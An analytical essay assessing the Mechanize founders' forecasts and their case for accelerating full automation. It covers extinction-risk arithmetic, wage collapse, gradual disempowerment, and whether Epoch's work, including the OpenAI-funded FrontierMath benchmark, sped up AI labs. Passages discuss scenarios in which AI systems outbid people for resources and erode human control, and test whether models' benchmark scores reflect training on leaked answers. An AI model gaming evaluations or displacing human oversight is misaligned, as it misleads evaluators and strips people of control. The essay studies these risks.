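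In May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that engineers had to keep coding agents on "a very short leash". Eighteen months later, the agents needed much less supervision, at least for work that a computer can check.

Erdil was right, though, that checkable tasks are only part of what matters. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. These results support the founders' view that good research takes more than solving well-defined problems.

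Besiroglu said it would be a "substantial update" if an AI could download a newly released video game with no guides online and play it to the end. METR's results don't show whether an AI can do this, because most of its tasks involve software. Even Mechanize's GBA Eval doesn't require agents to finish a game.

Erdil's revenue forecast is easier to check, because he expected Nvidia's growth to slow well before revenue reached his $20 trillion mark. Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising steadily since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Over that year, annualized revenue rose by almost $60 billion each quarter. If revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in 2032,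 as Erdil's extrapolation without a slowdown predicted.

There has been no slowdown so far. But Erdil's main comparison was with internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year for a decade before growth collapsed in 2000. Anyone who predicted that collapse in 1992 would have looked wrong for eight years. Besiroglu also gave a 40% chance of OpenAI's revenue reaching $100 billion, but that forecast can't be scored because he set no date.

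### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most important test of the founders' forecasts is the pace of AI research. Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he didn't expect "substantial acceleration of existing economic or algorithmic progress trends" until AI had automated much of the economy. By November 2026 AI had not done so, but AI research seemed to be speeding up anyway.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5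 to 2.8, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. That would count against the view that progress depends mainly on computing power. But the estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

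Erdil's forecast was wrong unless the lowest of these figures is right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team also hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

But a doubling doesn't show that a software singularity is coming. In the table above, ten times as much research labour more than doubles the speed of research even at σ = 0.7, the value at which a singularity fizzles out. Ruling that value out would take a speed-up well beyond fivefold on a fixed stock of chips, and Erdil's own threshold was tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The two sides disagree about whether it does.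 METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, which counts somewhat against the founders, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Have the founders changed their dates?

The founders' biggest forecasts have yet to be settled. The limits on computing power shouldn't take effect until around 2029 at the earliest, and nobody can yet say whether AI will fully take over ordinary jobs before it fully takes over research. Explosive growth could start decades from now and still fit the 2023 forecast. Erdil expected no dramatic rise in AI revenue per chip before the economy was largely automated, and thought it might fall by 2030. Revenue per chip had stayed at about $10,000 a year for the equivalent of one H100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, even as models improved greatly. A sharp rise while most people still have their jobs would be strong evidence against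 the founders' view.

It's unclear whether Erdil or Besiroglu has changed the 2040–2045 dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts both of them alongside other forecasters. Most of the others moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Everyone on the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, but the article doesn't say whether either founder was among them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a large update of this kind, from around 15% to a little under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028.

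The evidence since April 2025 should have led the founders to expect automation sooner. Time horizons have grown faster than the trend they doubted, Nvidia's revenue hasn't slowed down, and research has sped up before the rest of the economy. Full automation of remote work could still take until 2045, because models are still poor at work that needs judgement and nobody knows how long that will last. But Erdil gave it only about a 30% chance of happening by 2035, which now looks too low.

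## Why did the founders think faster automation is good, and do their arguments hold?

The founders expected full automation to take decades, but they wanted it sooner. They argued that faster automation would save the lives of people alive today, that new wealth would more than make up for lost wages, and that somebody would automate all work anyway. A researcher outside the company also defended faster automation, arguing that automating ordinary jobs is safer than racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

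### Earlier cures for people alive today

Barnett has made the medical argument most fully, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of living people. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and that delaying it would hardly reduce the risk. He also thinks nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over millions or billions of years, so people should base decisions on the effects they can foresee.

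Barnett would accept some delays, such as waiting a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which seems clearly worthwhile to him. But a decade's delay to cut the risk by one point doesn't seem worthwhile to him, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

Some simple arithmetic shows where the harder cases lie. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose powerful AI arrives a year earlier than it otherwise would, and that it prevents a fraction *f* of deaths. The earlier arrival saves 60 million × *f* people. Suppose it also raises the probability of human extinction by *r*. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 8 billion × *r*. The gain and the loss are equal when

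r = (60 million × f) / 8 billion = 0.0075 · f

Getting AI a year earlier is better for people alive today only if it adds less than 0.75*f* percentage points of risk, where *f* is the fraction of deaths AI would prevent. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the limit is about 0.38 points.

The gain from AI arriving a year earlier depends little on how quickly the new medicine spreads. Barnett expects the medicine to need a lot of new industry, just as MRI scanners needed large plants for liquefying helium. But AI's earlier arrival moves the whole sequence of cures forward by a year, so the total gain is still one year's prevented deaths at the final rate. How long the people saved go on to live matters more. If AI gives an old person only another ten years, while the average person has 40 years left to lose, the limit falls to about a quarter of 0.75*f*.

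The formula supports both of Barnett's verdicts. A one-year delay that removes ten points of risk saves 800 million lives in expectation, far more than die in a year. A ten-year delay that removes one point saves 80 million, while about 600 million people die in a decade at today's rate (not "nearly a billion", as Barnett says). The ten-year delay therefore loses more lives than it saves if AI would prevent more than about 13% of those deaths. But these are easy cases, since the first delay removes ten points of risk per year and the second removes a tenth of a point. Most of the disagreement is about the range in between.

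For example, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks another year of safety work would remove 5% of that risk should want the delay, because the reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more than 0.38. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should want the delay only if it would remove more than 38% of the risk. People with the same ethical views can therefore disagree about Mechanize because they estimate the risk differently. In an online comment, Barnett acknowledged that his case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low".

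Barnett's evidence that the risk is low comes mostly from the history of technology. Planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them. Barnett thinks AI is going the same way, since models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no evidence that they are only pretending to behave well. This is decent evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would leave no one to learn from it. A commenter under Barnett's post also pointed out that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. If safety comes from experience, that is a reason to release AI, but not to give people less time to learn from each version.

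The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a far more startling number from similar premises. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

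(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's 97% is so much higher than 0.75*f* because he compares launching now with never launching. A company that speeds up AI changes only the date, and the founders themselves think "never" is impossible. When Bostrom lets AI become safer over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this way of looking at the question all things considered.

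The argument depends mostly on medicine. The economist Chad Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that people would accept a 4% existential risk for greater wealth alone, but 25% or more if mortality were also cut in half.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to anyone doing the calculation on other people's behalf. He points out that people care about more than their own health and lifespan, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Barnett prefers a "presumption of liberty", because governments can enforce caution only by restricting people's freedom. That is a good principle for risks people take with their own lives, but AI developers would be risking everyone else's.

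### What if future people count?

Many effective altruists want to protect future generations as well as the living. In an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than faster progress. Barnett cites the essay's figure of more than 10²³ possible lives.

The table shows how much extra risk a one-year acceleration could add before it did more harm than good, assuming it prevented half of one year's deaths.

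| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Largest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 270 |
| The living and 100 billion future people | 108 billion | 1 in 3,600 |
| Everyone in Bostrom's future | 10²³ | 1 in 3 quadrillion |

The bottom row slightly understates the case for acceleration, because it leaves out any value in people settling space a year earlier. If the future lasts a billion years, one extra year might be worth a 1 in a billion risk of losing that future. But nobody could show that speeding up AI adds less risk than that.

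Barnett replies that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that killed all humans would presumably survive, build a civilization and perhaps settle the galaxy. He thinks this would be a disaster for 8 billion people but wouldn't destroy the future Bostrom wanted to protect. He also sees no good reason to think that advanced AI systems would lack consciousness or moral value.

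This reply works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. If an AI civilization were 99% as valuable as a human one, the missing 1% of 10²³ lives would still vastly outnumber the 8 billion people alive today. For their deaths to matter most, the two futures would have to be equally valuable on average to within about one part in ten trillion, and nobody knows the value of an AI civilization even to within 50%.

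Barnett's better reply is that we shouldn't base decisions on such numbers. He notes that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and asks why anyone should trust a forecast about the next billion years. But extinction's effects don't fade as a housing policy's do. Barnett answers that supporters of delay must show that a delay would permanently improve the future, not just postpone a world run by AI. He's right that we can't tell from large numbers whether a delay would help. Still, anyone who cares even moderately about future people should demand much stronger evidence of safety before speeding AI up, and the founders haven't provided it.

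### Can wealth replace wages?

The founders accept that automation will probably make wages collapse, perhaps below the level a person needs to survive (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, *Life after work*, 2025). *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), which Barnett wrote at Epoch three months before the launch, explains why. If companies can add AI workers faster than they can add machines, land or energy, each extra worker produces less and wages fall. Employers also won't pay a person more than it costs to run an AI that does the same job. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

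The founders answer that people also get income from investments, property and the state. They expect full automation to make the economy at least ten times larger, so that even a small investment would pay for a comfortable retirement. Governments, they say, would look after people who own nothing. As countries grew richer, their spending on pensions, health care and other support rose from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. The founders also compare workers to the children who had to work on farms and in factories until their families could afford for them to stop.

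The founders calculate that if the US economy were ten times larger, the country could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would be affordable, since paying $150,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, or 13% of an economy ten times today's $30 trillion.

The claim about small investments is much weaker. Suppose someone owns $20,000 of stock, and its value grows tenfold with the economy. At a 4% return, the stock would pay $8,000 a year. Even if the fraction of income going to owners of capital also tripled, it would pay only $24,000. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that 42% of Americans held no stock in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their home, and an ordinary house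 is of little use to an automated economy.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make incomes far more unequal. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for US incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. They suggest it could reach 0.95 after full automation, and keep rising if the rich save more and earn better returns. They think only a worldwide, highly progressive tax on capital or its income could prevent this. Patel, an investor in Mechanize, wrote in a note on the same essay, "We don't see an obvious solution to this problem."

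Everyone could be comfortable despite extreme inequality, but most people would depend on redistribution, not on their own savings. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) examine which kinds of redistribution would work. In their model, once AI can do all the thinking an economy needs, computers and robots become the bottleneck, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. They conclude that a tax on wages would raise very little, so governments would have to give everyone a stake in this capital or tax it to pay everyone a basic income.

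Founders and critics therefore agree that there would be enough money for everyone, but disagree about whether the people who had it would share it. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht places Mechanize among those who think that people care deeply about each other's welfare and would share if there were plenty. The founders' evidence is that governments already redistribute on a huge scale, which they think the rich would have stopped if they had the power. They qualify this by calling the risk of destitution small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most people live elsewhere. If the new medicine reached only rich countries, *f* would also be much smaller in the calculation above.

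### Would people keep any power?

Governments have so far redistributed wealth to people they needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and soldiers. If AI provided all three, governments would have less reason to listen to the public. The title refers to the loss of human influence that could follow once the economy and the state no longer need human work.

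Kulveit and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy as AI systems make more of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Neither requires an AI to rebel. Companies that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence politics.

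The founders' favourite example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. The founders expect automation to put people in the position of Qatari citizens, with AI systems in the position of the migrants. But Qatari citizens benefit because their state controls both the gas and the migrants. To benefit in the same way, people would need to keep similar control over AI systems that ran most of the economy. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) adds that in most countries with large resource revenues, the elite profits and ordinary people suffer. He attributes the exceptions to citizens' ability to credibly threaten the state, which automated repression might take away.

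Pensioners are a better example for the founders. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. But pensioners can vote, and younger workers expect to retire. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't prove that voting would stop protecting people once governments no longer needed workers, because no country has been in that position. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection doesn't help the founders, who expect such progress too.

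When Mechanize launched, Kulveit applied the argument to it in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. He said that automating the economy as soon as possible without a solution to disempowerment was like building superintelligence without a plan for keeping it safe. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the founders' work at Epoch but expected automation to be "a huge loss for most humans".

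Barnett took this danger more seriously at Epoch. In a passage quoted by Drago, he wrote that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI might then be bad for human welfare. *Life after work* leaves this out. Its optimism about rich democracies may well be right for the first few decades, but it supports automation without giving a reason to hurry. Voters would have to secure a claim on capital while employers and governments still needed them, and faster automation would leave them less time.

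### Is full automation inevitable?

If all this is going to happen anyway, it may seem pointless to object to one company. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still gets to the bottom. Their argument has three steps:

1. Once the necessary earlier inventions exist, someone soon makes the next one.
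2. Nobody can suppress a technology for long if it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
3. AI that replaces workers will eventually offer such an advantage over AI that only helps them.

The evidence for the first step is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the US and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy without contact. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

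For the second step, the founders contrast nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain likewise failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the 19th century, and the US failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. The founders accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

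The third step depends on scale. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, a startup that builds AI to work for individual users, disputes each step of the argument. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, even though some built long, straight roads. Europeans lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. So societies don't always develop the same technologies in the same order. A list of simultaneous inventions also can't show how many possible inventions nobody made.

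Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time solar power was a poor substitute for coal, but governments subsidised it, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply, and it became competitive. Governments helped create a substitute that the market alone would have produced later, if at all. He wants people to do the same for AI that assists workers. Choosing to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones is called *differential technological development*.

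This is a good answer to the claim that people can't steer technology. It is less convincing as a forecast that AI assistants will stay competitive with AI workers. Solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, so solar only had to become cheaper. An AI assistant needs a person to use it, and people are expensive and slow to train. Drago could fairly say in October 2025 that assistants were more useful than autonomous agents, but agents now need much less supervision. He admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work.

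The founders are therefore probably right that someone will automate most work eventually, unless governments cooperate to an unusual degree. But they concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". If people can affect when automation happens, showing that it is inevitable doesn't settle whether to speed it up.

### Can a company hasten the inevitable without being responsible for it?

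Drago calls the founders' view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved. He thinks it lets people speed up a harmful technology and feel blameless. He also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability wouldn't need to do anything, and that Mechanize promotes the idea to recruit engineers. Mechanize's essay does end with a job advert that invites readers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

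The point about doing nothing goes too far. A doctor might believe that someone will eventually cure a disease and still work hard to cure it ten years sooner. The founders say much the same about automation, and they openly argue that it is desirable rather than asking to be excused for doing harm.

Still, the founders can't take credit for bringing benefits sooner without taking responsibility for bringing harms sooner, and the company's small influence reduces both equally. By the generous estimate above, Mechanize brought powerful AI forward by about three days for each year it operated. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, getting it three days sooner would save about 250,000 people. By the same formula, adding more than about 1 in 32,000 to the risk of extinction would do the living more harm than good.

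If rivals would have done the same work at the same time, Mechanize had no effect on when automation happens. In that case it caused no extra deaths and saved no lives, so the medical argument gives the founders no reason to have started it. Inevitability makes them less responsible for whether automation happens, but not for how much sooner it happens because of them.

### Is automating ordinary work safer than racing to superintelligence?

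Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, was one of the few people in the field to defend the announcement. He considered general superintelligence very dangerous and wanted developers to put more effort into specialised AI. He saw a company that set out to automate ordinary labour as a step in the right direction.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that Mechanize's product was "one of the *least* specialized AI products" he had ever heard a company pitch. To do an accountant's job, an AI needs the skills in the founders' announcement, such as finishing long and loosely defined tasks, but it could use them just as well to run a research laboratory or carry out a cyberattack. Ngo expected autonomy to be the last major part of AGI to arrive, so a company working on it might remove the final obstacle to AGI. Kulveit made the related point that such skills make raw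 intelligence more useful, which gives laboratories a stronger reason to race for more of it.

Mowshowitz thought that whether faster automation is good depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it is decades away, automating office work mostly brings practical benefits, and speeding it up could make sense. If it is close, training AI to do office work helps superintelligence arrive sooner and leaves less time to prepare. The founders' forecasts of a late arrival therefore supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's defence, but those forecasts now look less likely to be right than they did in April 2025.

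Barnett himself doesn't accept the distinction the defence relies on. A commenter under his 2026 post suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general language models. Barnett replied that general agents able to replace workers would do far more for human health, and that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky."

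Mechanize eventually specialised in automating software engineering, a narrower goal than automating every job. But software engineering is also the kind of ordinary work that most directly helps AI laboratories build more powerful models.

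## Had Epoch's research and benchmarks already been speeding up AI?

In a reply to Besiroglu that Dyos quoted, one user on X took the launch of Mechanize as "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". The user was claiming that the companies that build the most advanced models had been using Epoch's work to improve them before April 2025. If so, the founders went on doing openly, after they left, what Epoch had already been doing with a safety funder's money.

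Epoch concedes part of this. Seven weeks after the launch, Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence". He cited its mathematics benchmark, its studies of what could hold back scaling and its research on scaling laws, but added that advancing AI was not the goal. So the dispute is about how much Epoch's work helped developers, and how.

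Epoch's work could have sped up AI in four ways. Developers could have used its technical results to train better models, or aimed their research at its benchmarks. Its charts could have drawn money and talent into AI. And its staff could have picked up skills and contacts they later used elsewhere. In each case it matters what the laboratories already knew, because information they already had would not have sped them up.

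### What was the Chinchilla correction worth?

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which all three founders wrote with a colleague, Josh You, corrected a mistake in one of the most influential papers on training language models. It is the best candidate for a technical result that developers could use.

A team at Google's DeepMind had written the original in 2022. They wanted to know how a developer should spend a fixed amount of computing power. It can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Since compute depends on the number of parameters *N* times the number of tokens *D*, doubling one means halving the other. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and described the prediction error *L* with this equation:

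L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.

The DeepMind team worked out the best split in three ways. Two of them pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind followed that rule when it trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. But the third, fitting the equation to the team's data, implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

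The Epoch researchers wanted to know why the equation disagreed. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they extracted it from a chart in the paper, where the position of each dot showed a model's size and compute and its colour showed the error. They recovered 240 usable data points and got a different fit:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

This equation implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other results.

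The researchers traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the main text. Because *D* is often around 100 billion, this rounding makes the last term about 13% too big. The more serious mistake was in the fitting software. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, so the software stopped searching before it had found the best values. This also made DeepMind's margins of error far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the problem with the software.

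A laboratory that had Chinchilla's computing budget and relied only on the faulty equation would have trained a model with 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, when 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens would have been better. According to Epoch's equation, the model's error would have been 1.978 instead of 1.974. With the better split, the laboratory could have reached 1.978 with about 15% less compute. Training compute has recently been growing fivefold a year, so that reduction equals about five weeks of growth.

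That would be a real acceleration, but there is no sign that any laboratory was in this position. DeepMind itself had used 20 tokens per parameter. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek had found in their own experiments that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate. Large laboratories can also learn from their own training runs, so they don't need to extract data from a chart.

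Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. DeepMind's paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, so they tried three interpretations, which differed by up to 15.2%. The ratio barely changed. They used Epoch's code, so they didn't test Epoch's fit independently. But if the rule is that robust, the main practical implication of Epoch's correction was that laboratories should carry on as before.

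The critics' best evidence is a remark at the end of *Chinchilla Scaling*. The Epoch researchers noted that, for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, their data were consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They wrote that tighter estimates would "save a meaningful fraction of that amount of compute". They clearly understood that research like theirs could save AI companies money, and they didn't seem to mind. But they didn't supply the tighter estimates, and a company about to use that much compute on one model had a strong incentive to produce its own.

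Most of Epoch's other technical papers are even less useful to someone training a model. An engineer can't work out which algorithm to use from an estimate that improvements in algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months.

### Who paid for FrontierMath, and who saw the problems?

The charge is more serious when it comes to benchmarks, because here a laboratory paid for the work and got something its rivals didn't.

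Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved less than 2% of them. More than 70 mathematicians wrote the problems. To prevent leaks, Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors. Most people assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

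OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath. Nat Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, paid for a pilot, and Epoch then approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It could see all of these problems, and all of the solutions except the 50 that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

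Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but got it only in December. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new reasoning model, o3, and reported that the model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. A few hours earlier Epoch had added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

The arrangement became a scandal in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying. Besiroglu replied there for Epoch, calling the lack of openness a mistake and writing that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work". Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not which one.

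Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI because of its contract, but it says the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Most contributors weren't told even that. Sevilla later wrote that Epoch had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train models on the problems. Several readers told him to get it in writing, and one offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. Besiroglu wrote as if the set of held-back problems already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's 25% score until it had done its own test.

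The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers some innocent explanations. OpenAI may have let the model think for longer or given it better tools, and OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

### Did OpenAI gain from its access?

OpenAI may have trained its models on the answers. Epoch can test for this by comparing the models' scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. A model that had learned the answers would do much better on the first group.

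Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026. By then the benchmark had a main set of 290 problems (Tiers 1–3) and a harder set of 48 (Tier 4). OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems in the main set and 28 in Tier 4. On the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither gap was statistically significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. The results for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, were similar. It solved eight Tier 4 problems, including five that OpenAI didn't have, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

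So OpenAI probably kept its promise about training. But a company can use a benchmark to speed up its research without training on it. Suppose its researchers have ten ideas for improving a model's reasoning. They can train ten versions, run each one on FrontierMath overnight and keep the idea that scores best. A company that can only ask Epoch to test a finished product learns how good the product is, but not which ideas made it better. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that "evaluating many small models and checkpoints helps you get further faster."

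Epoch's comparison can't detect whether FrontierMath helped OpenAI pick better methods, because better methods would make its models better at mathematics in general and raise their scores on all the problems.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a tweet in which Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the benchmark had played any part in guiding the company's work on o1 or o3. This is believable, because work on the problems seems to have started around September 2024 and OpenAI presented o3 that December. The post had repeated a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, and its author accepted that this was a mistake if McAleese was right. But the denial covers only those two models, and OpenAI has owned the problems ever since.

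There are also practical limits on what OpenAI could learn this way. Very hard problems are useless for comparing small experimental models that can't solve any of them. Even for good models, the results are noisy. If two versions solve 25% and 30% of 240 problems, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the five-point gap could easily be luck. Repeating the test would reduce the noise, but OpenAI could still detect only fairly large improvements. FrontierMath could have been a useful guide for perhaps a year and a half, from when models began to solve a fair share of the problems until they could solve most of them.

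The scores since then suggest that private access wasn't very important:

| When | Model | Main set | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best models available | under 2% | not yet created |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, tested by OpenAI | about 25% | not yet created |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (corrected problems) | 87% | 88% |

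The last row is not quite comparable with the others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and that scores rose across the board after Epoch fixed the errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Still, the leading model in June 2026 came from Anthropic, which had no access to the private problems. That would be surprising if owning FrontierMath had given OpenAI a large advantage.

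FrontierMath's public scores may have sped up everyone by turning mathematics into a race, but AI companies had plenty of reasons to work on mathematics anyway. Computers can check the answers, which makes the subject ideal for reinforcement learning.

### Would OpenAI have got its problems anyway?

A reader of the LessWrong post estimated from Epoch's job adverts that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. OpenAI could easily have paid mathematicians that much itself. On this view, Epoch was a convenient contractor that saved OpenAI at most a few months of organising.

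But some mathematicians might have refused to work for OpenAI, and others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit. Some apparently thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI. Epoch's good name and the secrecy about OpenAI's involvement may therefore have got OpenAI problems that its money alone would not have. Nobody has published a count of the contributors who would have refused, and I doubt there were enough to make much difference to a set of 300 problems.

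### Warnings that double as targets

Richard Ngo had described the general problem before the FrontierMath story broke. On 17 December 2024, three days before OpenAI presented o3, he wrote that safety researchers who feared AI would soon automate AI research were publishing tests of that ability and raising awareness of it inside the laboratories. He pointed out that these steps were "very similar to the actions you'd take to accelerate automated AI R&D". When Mechanize launched, he added that tests do a lot to focus laboratories' attention, and that laboratory researchers had often described a lack of tests as a bottleneck. Mowshowitz reproduces both comments.

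Ngo was writing about tests of AI research, not mathematics, and his warning applies at least as much to METR as to Epoch. The problem seems hard to avoid, because a test can serve as a public warning only if it measures something important, and laboratories want to get better at important things. Keeping the problems private helps, because researchers can't then run the test every night. Epoch gave up that protection for the one company that was paying for FrontierMath.

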